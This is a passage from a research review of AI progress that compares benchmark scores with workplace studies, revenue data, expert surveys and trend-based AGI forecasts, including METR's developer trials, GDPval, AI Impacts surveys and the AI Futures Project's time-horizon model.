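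Extra words alone did not hurt performance. Irrelevant numbers hurt it somewhat, and a misleading suggestion about how to use them hurt it more. At least part of the kiwi mistake therefore comes from misjudging which facts matter, a weakness that could also show up with real documents full of irrelevant figures.

The best explanation for the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 is that models lacked the necessary skills, since the games were new and required abilities that the grid puzzles barely used. Targeted training is a likely reason some gaps then closed quickly. The reversal experiments show that such training can work, and AI companies have an incentive to improve on any famous test. However, general improvement would produce much the same pattern, and models were getting better at long programming tasks over the same months. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing what a model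 practised or using a test its developer couldn't have prepared for.

### How well people transfer

People also struggle when a familiar task changes. Most adults would add slowly in base 9 and make mistakes, and few can recite the alphabet backwards as fast as forwards. When teachers say that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and ask how old the captain is, many young pupils add the numbers and answer 36, a mistake much like the one with the kiwis. A fall in a model's score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a general ability, unless people with that ability would have done better.

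Wu and colleagues expect that people would lose accuracy under time pressure but recover it if they had long enough to think and check their work. They didn't test this. In their experiments, GPT-4 regained a good deal of accuracy when given worked examples, but still scored more than ten points below its base 10 score. Reasoning models now spend much longer working through a problem than GPT-4 did, and the strongest have closed several of the old gaps, which is consistent with what Wu and colleagues expect of people.

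People outperformed models more clearly on ARC-AGI-3, where they worked out games they had never seen and the models of March 2026 almost completely failed. But people had an advantage there too, because they had spent years exploring unfamiliar places and objects. A model without comparable experience might need a lot of practice on one game before it could learn the next one quickly.

A model's narrow gains are still narrow even though people have similar limits. Doing more mathematics doesn't turn a good mathematician into a good lawyer, so society trains lawyers separately. AI developers can do the same, and they can copy a model trained in law as often as they like. If gains carry over only to closely related tasks, the speed of progress towards general intelligence will depend heavily on how quickly developers can build good training for each remaining kind of work.

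## Test scores compared with real work

Employers care most about whether gains on tests carry over to the job. Researchers have studied this by having people work with and without AI, and by asking professionals to judge what models produce. They mostly find smaller and less even gains than test scores suggest, although many of the models they used are now more than a year old.

### Consultants using GPT-4

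*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers measured how well each consultant worked unaided, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which took ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes.

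On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

AI made the consultants less accurate on the brand case. Without it, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis.

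The researchers chose the brand case because it was beyond GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. A current model might well solve it. The more lasting finding is that experienced professionals, doing work much like their own, often failed to notice that the model was wrong. The paper's title refers to this problem as a "jagged frontier" because two tasks can look equally hard to a person even when a model can do only one of them.

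### Experienced programmers using AI

People can also misjudge whether AI is saving them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

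The trial measured the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the main analysis corrects for that.

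| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| Programmers, after the work | 20% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for the AI's output and checking it, while the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, and they complained that it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

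Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) goes through the likely objections. The programmers might have worked extra hard without AI to outdo it, but the effect didn't fade as the novelty wore off. They might have abandoned the tasks that were most tedious by hand, but they left only 13 unfinished, split evenly between those done with AI and those done without it. The result seems sound for these programmers and these tools. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it more widely, since AI might save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

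METR's second experiment suggests a speed-up but can't show how large it is. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

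A minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

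One programmer avoided submitting tasks to the experiment that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the other nine, the experiment will show no saving.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people judging their own productivity. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and its programmers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. Their mistake is also a reason to discount the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported. Seven respondents to METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain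 on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Automatic tests can give a model credit for work that a person would send back. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on its own on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use without changes. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which covers the same tasks, lists the problems as missing tests, poor formatting and low general quality.

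In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who approve changes to real projects, to review 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. On average, approval was 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

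The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers rejected many solutions only for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which better instructions might fix. They rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject solutions that work, because programmers write the tests to check one particular change. METR found this on only 1 of the 27 tasks it checked, too few to explain the gap.

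Test scores clearly overstated how much usable code the models in METR's study wrote, but they may not have overstated how fast the models were improving. Adjusted approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had set a record, the difference fell to 4 points a year, which chance could easily produce. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

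### Two benchmarks of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test models on the kind of work people are paid for, but models' scores on them are far apart. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, each requiring a product such as a report or a spreadsheet, according to Margondai and colleagues. Professionals compare a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

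The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Reviewers compare the AI's version of a project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
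| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Freelancers had already done them |
| Common products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| What counts as success | As good as the expert's work, or better | Acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
| Score of a model from late 2025 | About 71% (GPT-5.2) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

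The types of work explain part of the difference. Language models work best with text and numbers, whereas a freelance project may need specialist design software and the ability to judge whether a building or an animation looks right. The freelance projects are also longer on average, and a client may reject a whole project because of one bad part. If a model does each part of a ten-part job acceptably 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, all ten parts will be acceptable only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A model could therefore do well on single documents and still fail almost every large project.

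Scores on the two benchmarks also rose at different rates. Margondai and colleagues report that GDPval scores roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 3.75% meant going from six projects to nine, too few to show a trend. When nearly every attempt fails, a benchmark can also hide real progress, because a model that gets most of a project right scores the same as one that gets none of it right. Later models probably score higher on both benchmarks.

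Margondai and colleagues also have reservations about GDPval, because its graders often disagreed with one another and OpenAI both built the benchmark and reported the results. They criticise the popular claim that models do these tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That figure covers only running the model, and leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, checking the result and fitting it into their other work.

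### From more code to more software

A gain in one part of a job can produce a smaller gain in the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Each release therefore involved up to 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Since 180% is their highest figure for coding, the typical gap between growth in coding and growth in releases may be smaller.

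One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose coding had taken up about 36% of the work, and planning, testing and review the rest. By the earlier formula for a research project, making coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would then make releases 1.3 times as fast.

Another explanation is that coding activity overstates the work done. Becker and colleagues note that with AI a programmer may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. In their own trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take, but finished more slowly. Downloads are also limited by how much software people want, and people don't gain time to use apps when more are released.

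Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that its developers accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By their estimates, a small but growing share of daily contributions would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours. Because these changes went into a real product, they are better evidence of useful output than code that has only passed a test. But the estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI an engineer might have written a simpler version or decided that the change wasn't worth making.

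### Revenue as a measure of pace

Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on researchers choosing the right tasks. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game: companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more use out of it. Even without the shift in market share described earlier, revenue growth can be hard to interpret, because revenue combines several things:

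revenue = number of customers × work per customer × price per unit of work

If an AI company halves its prices and customers give its models three times as much work, its revenue rises by 50% while the work done rises by 200%. Todd thinks competition from free models usually keeps prices below what the work is worth, so revenue is more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it. But a shortage can push prices up. He reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. If AI companies passed an increase like that on to customers, their revenue could grow even if their models didn't improve.

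Revenue can keep rising for years after a model becomes useful, as more people learn about it and find ways to use it. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of US workers who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If the survey represents customers in general, most of that growth came from existing users spending more. They may have spent more because better models could do longer jobs, which would reflect real progress.

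Spending also depends on expectations. A company may buy AI for all its staff before it knows whether they will benefit, then cancel a year later. Computing power also limits how much AI companies can sell. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, and Todd doubts this can last, partly because there isn't enough computing power. Revenue is therefore good evidence that customers find AI increasingly useful, but a poor guide to when the models began improving faster.

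### Missing ability, unreliable performance and slow adoption

A model with high test scores may contribute little at work because it can't do part of the job, succeeds only some of the time, or hasn't been adopted yet. Having the model attempt the same task several times helps to tell these causes apart. If it fails every time, even with the right tools and information, it lacks an ability the task requires. If it succeeds on six attempts out of ten, it has the ability but is unreliable. If it nearly always succeeds and people still do the task by hand, the cause is slow adoption.

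GPT-4's failure on the brand case looks like a lack of ability, at least with the prompts the consultants used. The complaint that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about a software project is harder to classify. A newly hired programmer would also lack that knowledge but pick it up over several months. Margondai and colleagues point out that models in use don't keep learning from experience as people do. Part of what's missing is therefore the ability to learn on the job, though better notes and longer prompts can make up for some of this.

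Margondai and colleagues also describe Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business that a model has to run over a long period. Every model tested in early 2025 had some runs that went irrecoverably wrong, and results varied widely between runs.

An unreliable model can even slow its user down. Suppose writing a prompt and checking the answer takes 35 minutes in total, and the user has to do the whole task by hand if the answer is wrong. Without AI, the task takes an expert 60 minutes and a newcomer 120.

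| | Without AI | AI right 45% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60 minutes | 68 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Newcomer | 120 minutes | 101 minutes | 47 minutes |

The newcomer starts to save time once the AI is right 29% of the time, but the expert only at 58%, so an AI that is 45% reliable speeds the newcomer up and slows the expert down. This fits METR's first trial, in which programmers lost the most time on the work they knew best, and it may help explain why the weaker consultants gained more from GPT-4. Because break-even points differ, a steady rise in reliability can produce a rapid rise in usefulness as the AI passes them for one group of workers after another. Someone who looked only at workplace results could mistake this for a sudden acceleration in the models' progress.

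Slow adoption is the hardest cause to measure, because people often have good reason to wait. It is sensible for an expert to ignore a tool that is right 45% of the time. Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain METR's first result, since Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Reorganising a company probably takes much longer than learning a code editor. A firm that writes software three times as fast will gain little if it still approves releases at a monthly meeting.

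Whether slow adoption delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. It does if AGI means AI that has replaced most workers, because hurdles such as approval meetings then push back its arrival. If AGI means AI that could do most people's work, slow adoption doesn't delay it, though it may delay the evidence that it has arrived.

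## Expert surveys and public forecasts of general intelligence

AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate when machines could do all human work, ignoring delays in adoption. It words the question in terms of either tasks or occupations, and the answers are more than fifty years apart even though the two achievements are nearly the same. Public forecasting sites and expert panels use still other definitions, so their dates can differ even when the forecasters agree about the technology.

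### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. Its two questions about general human-level ability concern:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

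Both questions leave out work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
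|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | – | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 sample comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The figures for the newest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers to that survey were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026, and they predate almost all the reasoning models.

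Low response rates matter if people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Grace points out in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, according to Portfolio.hu, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on.

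Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Each change shortened the remaining wait by about a third, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. In the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved by only one year. The researchers seem to have reconsidered the whole timescale after ChatGPT and GPT-4, without changing their minds about jobs in particular.

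Expected dates for specific tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a payment website, and the average date came forward by one year. Respondents expected 21 of the tasks sooner than before and 11 later. They had already expected most of the tasks in less than ten years, so those dates could not come forward as far.

The form of the question also changes the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first method gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it can't explain the shift, because both surveys mixed the two methods and even the 34-year figure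 is shorter than the combined figure for 2022.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 but full automation a 10% chance only by 2037, and the gap between the two forecasts widens after that. The two forecasts should be about the same. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

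Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which would explain so large a gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The other difference is a more promising explanation. Just before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

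Naming a hard case, such as surgeons, can greatly change an answer about "every task", because people who haven't just been thinking about one may take the phrase to mean "tasks in general". Read literally, "every" sets a strict condition. If someone gives each of 20 occupations a 95% chance of being automatable by 2060, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are automatable is only 36% (0.95²⁰). The same arithmetic applies to "every task", with far more probabilities to multiply.

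A third estimate from the same survey fits this explanation. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. Researchers may answer the HLMI question by extending the progress they see in their field, and the occupation question by picturing a whole job, including parts that no benchmark measures. Similarly, METR's programmers found that code could pass its tests and still not be ready to use.

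AI Impacts could test this guess by asking half the sample about the surgeon and the salesperson before the HLMI question and seeing whether the date changes. Until then, the gap shows that at least one of the two dates is badly wrong, but not which one. There is also no good reason to choose a date midway between them.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by specific tests rather than with phrases like "every task." It has two long-running questions, one on "weakly general" AI and one on general AI. To meet the definition in either question, a single system must pass all four tests in that question's column.

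| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in text, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass as human for two hours with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences that test what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
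| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies the harder question and adds the condition that at least some people must be able to meet every criterion.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 on 31 August 2025. It was October 2027 by 30 October, and 23 August 2028 in the site's list of questions from 26 July 2026, the latest available. The forecast date thus became 16 months later in under a year, while benchmark scores were rising quickly.

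Two of the tests now look easy. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics and 87.5% on a set of sentences that test what a pronoun refers to. Models are more likely to be lagging on the video game. Early ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that they were still poor at learning unfamiliar games for most of the period in which the forecast date moved later.

The rules also cause problems. A model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. The Loebner Prize has ended. AI companies train their chatbots to say they are AI, and have little reason to prepare one to fool judges. Someone would have to build or adapt a system for these four tests and run them all, which would attract less attention than a new record in mathematics.

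These obstacles help explain why the question is still open. The slipping date has a simpler explanation, which needs no change of opinion about AI. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 9 January 2026. It didn't. If the remaining 75% keeps its shape, the new median falls where the old forecast reached:

25% + (75% / 2) = 62.5%

The old forecast reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the forecast reaches 62.5% in November 2028. The same calculation using all the probability that had lapsed by late July 2026 gives July 2029. The probability per month probably falls towards 2030, which would make both dates somewhat earlier. The actual median of August 2028 is therefore about what one would expect if forecasters hadn't changed their minds or had become a little more optimistic.

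Forecasts for the harder question moved earlier instead. The Metaculus date was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in the July list. Forecasters had put only a 25% chance on it happening before October 2028, so little of their probability was on dates that had already passed. If they had come to believe that AI was slowing down, this date should have moved later too.

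Even the harder question measures general intelligence in an odd way. Current robots do badly at ordinary household tasks, so the model car may well be the last test that a system passes, and the forecast would then largely be about robots' manual dexterity. The MMLU rule is also odd, because if the errors in that exam's answer key cluster in one subject, a model could score below 75% in it by answering correctly.

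### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical
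- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

This definition leaves out robotics, but it is not met if good professionals still outperform AI in even one non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

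The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and put the date at 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. For someone who gave the median expert's answers, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the chance conditional on agreement reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), around 2057. Comparing 2050 directly with a date from another survey therefore makes the experts look about seven years more optimistic than they are.

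The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss a correction the institute made after confusing the two on an earlier question. A forecaster who expects 40% of the panel to describe progress as rapid doesn't necessarily see a 40% chance of rapid progress. The confusion is less serious for AGI, but a panel could take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition.

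Experts have been too cautious on nearer-term questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But that meant solving only five of the section's 15 problems. A commenter on the post notes that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so the number of problems solved by at least one model rose by only two. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

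The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are harder to defend. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of more than two years, compared with about four months recently. Some experts may have expected METR to run out of long tasks, which would delay the measurement but not the ability itself.

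Experts who expect such a slowdown in software tasks will expect AGI to arrive late. If the slowdown doesn't come, their 2050 forecast deserves less weight. AGI may still not be close, though, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, and software is among the easiest for AI to get better at.

### Comparing the definitions

The dates don't line up with how demanding the definitions are.

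| Definition | Includes physical work? | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, one task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Yes, every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Yes, every occupation | 2098 |

HLMI is in most respects harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, since it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the forecast date for HLMI is eight years earlier, from a survey taken sixteen months before the Institute's. Definitions therefore can't explain all of the differences between the dates, so the respondents and the wording of the questions must matter too. Surveys also define HLMI differently. A 2019 survey of researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022),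 required machines to beat only the median paid worker, on 90% of economically relevant tasks.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) try to measure how close AI is to general intelligence instead of predicting when it will arrive. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. They score AI on ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of data on human mental tests.

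| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in about 29 months. Extrapolating that rate to 100% in early 2029 is unreliable, because progress was uneven across abilities. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further gains have to come from the other abilities, and it had made no progress on speed or on either long-term memory ability.

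Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next loses only a tenth of the marks, although it would struggle in almost any job that takes more than a day to learn. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise criticises the use of a plain average and proposes a measure that takes account of balance between the abilities. (It gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the ten scores add up to 57.)

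A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives zero to any system that scores zero in any row. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. Publishing all ten scores avoids choosing between averages, and shows that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but still lacked something most jobs need.

Choosing the abilities in advance helps because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says, it prevents a system from passing by excelling on a favourable subset of tests. But the paper also notes that the definition covers only known kinds of ability and does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. A developer could in principle train a system for each of the ten abilities separately and reach 100% without any transfer between them.

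### Evidence about AI and evidence about opinion

Surveys measure opinion directly, but they are evidence about AI only so far as the respondents know something relevant and use it well. A large sample doesn't improve the respondents' knowledge or judgment, so with 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts can estimate the average researcher's view quite precisely even if that view is mistaken.

AI Impacts also asked researchers whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that progress has accelerated. In earlier surveys, 67% chose the second half in 2016 and 56% in 2022. Acceleration could produce a majority every time, but so could researchers finding recent work more eventful or understanding it better. The answers also don't isolate the years since 2023,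 when benchmarks suggest the pace picked up.

An average forecast may change between surveys because different people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason to follow individual forecasters, some of whom moved their predicted AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. AI Impacts partly addressed the problem in 2023 by checking that respondents from the four newly added publication venues held similar views to those from the original two. The Forecasting Research Institute can address it more directly because it surveys the same people again. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose modestly. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

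Even if researchers really did change their minds, their new forecasts may add little independent evidence. If they predicted earlier dates because they had seen GPT-4's scores, counting both the scores and the survey as signs of faster progress counts the scores twice. Surveys add the most evidence when respondents have unpublished information, and the people most likely to have it work at the companies that AI Impacts has trouble reaching.

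Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are highly reliable. Her argument is a fair reason to survey researchers, but not to plan around 2042 in particular.

Forecasters can be judged partly by their record on questions that have already resolved. AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment website and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, so their answers on such tasks can soon be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify which of its panellists were most accurate on near-term questions and what they believe about other topics. Their AGI dates would deserve more attention than the panel's median, although skill at predicting next year's programming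 scores may not carry over to forecasts about 2050.

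## Forecast models that infer general intelligence from narrower abilities

A forecast model sets out the steps from today's measurements to a date for AGI, whereas a survey respondent can name a year without giving reasons. A reader who disagrees with the model's date can therefore find the step responsible and change it. The best-documented model comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming, then AI research, then nearly all other intellectual work, mostly within 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

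### From a trend to a date

To build the simplest kind of forecast, a forecaster picks a measured ability, extends its trend, decides what level would be enough and adds time for whatever the measure leaves out. With METR's time horizon, the calculation is:

date = start + D × log₂(H / h) + gap

- h is the horizon at the start.
- H is the horizon that the forecaster thinks would be enough.
- D is the doubling time.
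- The gap is the extra time for abilities that the horizon doesn't measure.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The table shows when that horizon would reach four possible thresholds, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and a gap of zero.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
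| 1 month | 5.8 | November 2028 | March 2028 |
| 1 year | 9.3 | July 2030 | May 2029 |
| 3 years | 10.9 | April 2031 | November 2029 |
| 100 years | 16.0 | August 2033 | August 2031 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Kokotajlo asked in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) whether a month would be enough to automate programming or whether it would take 100 years.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the table, that cut brings the date forward by six to nine months. His actual median for automated programming moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. He had shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update mentions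 no change to his threshold, so the pace probably mattered more than the threshold.

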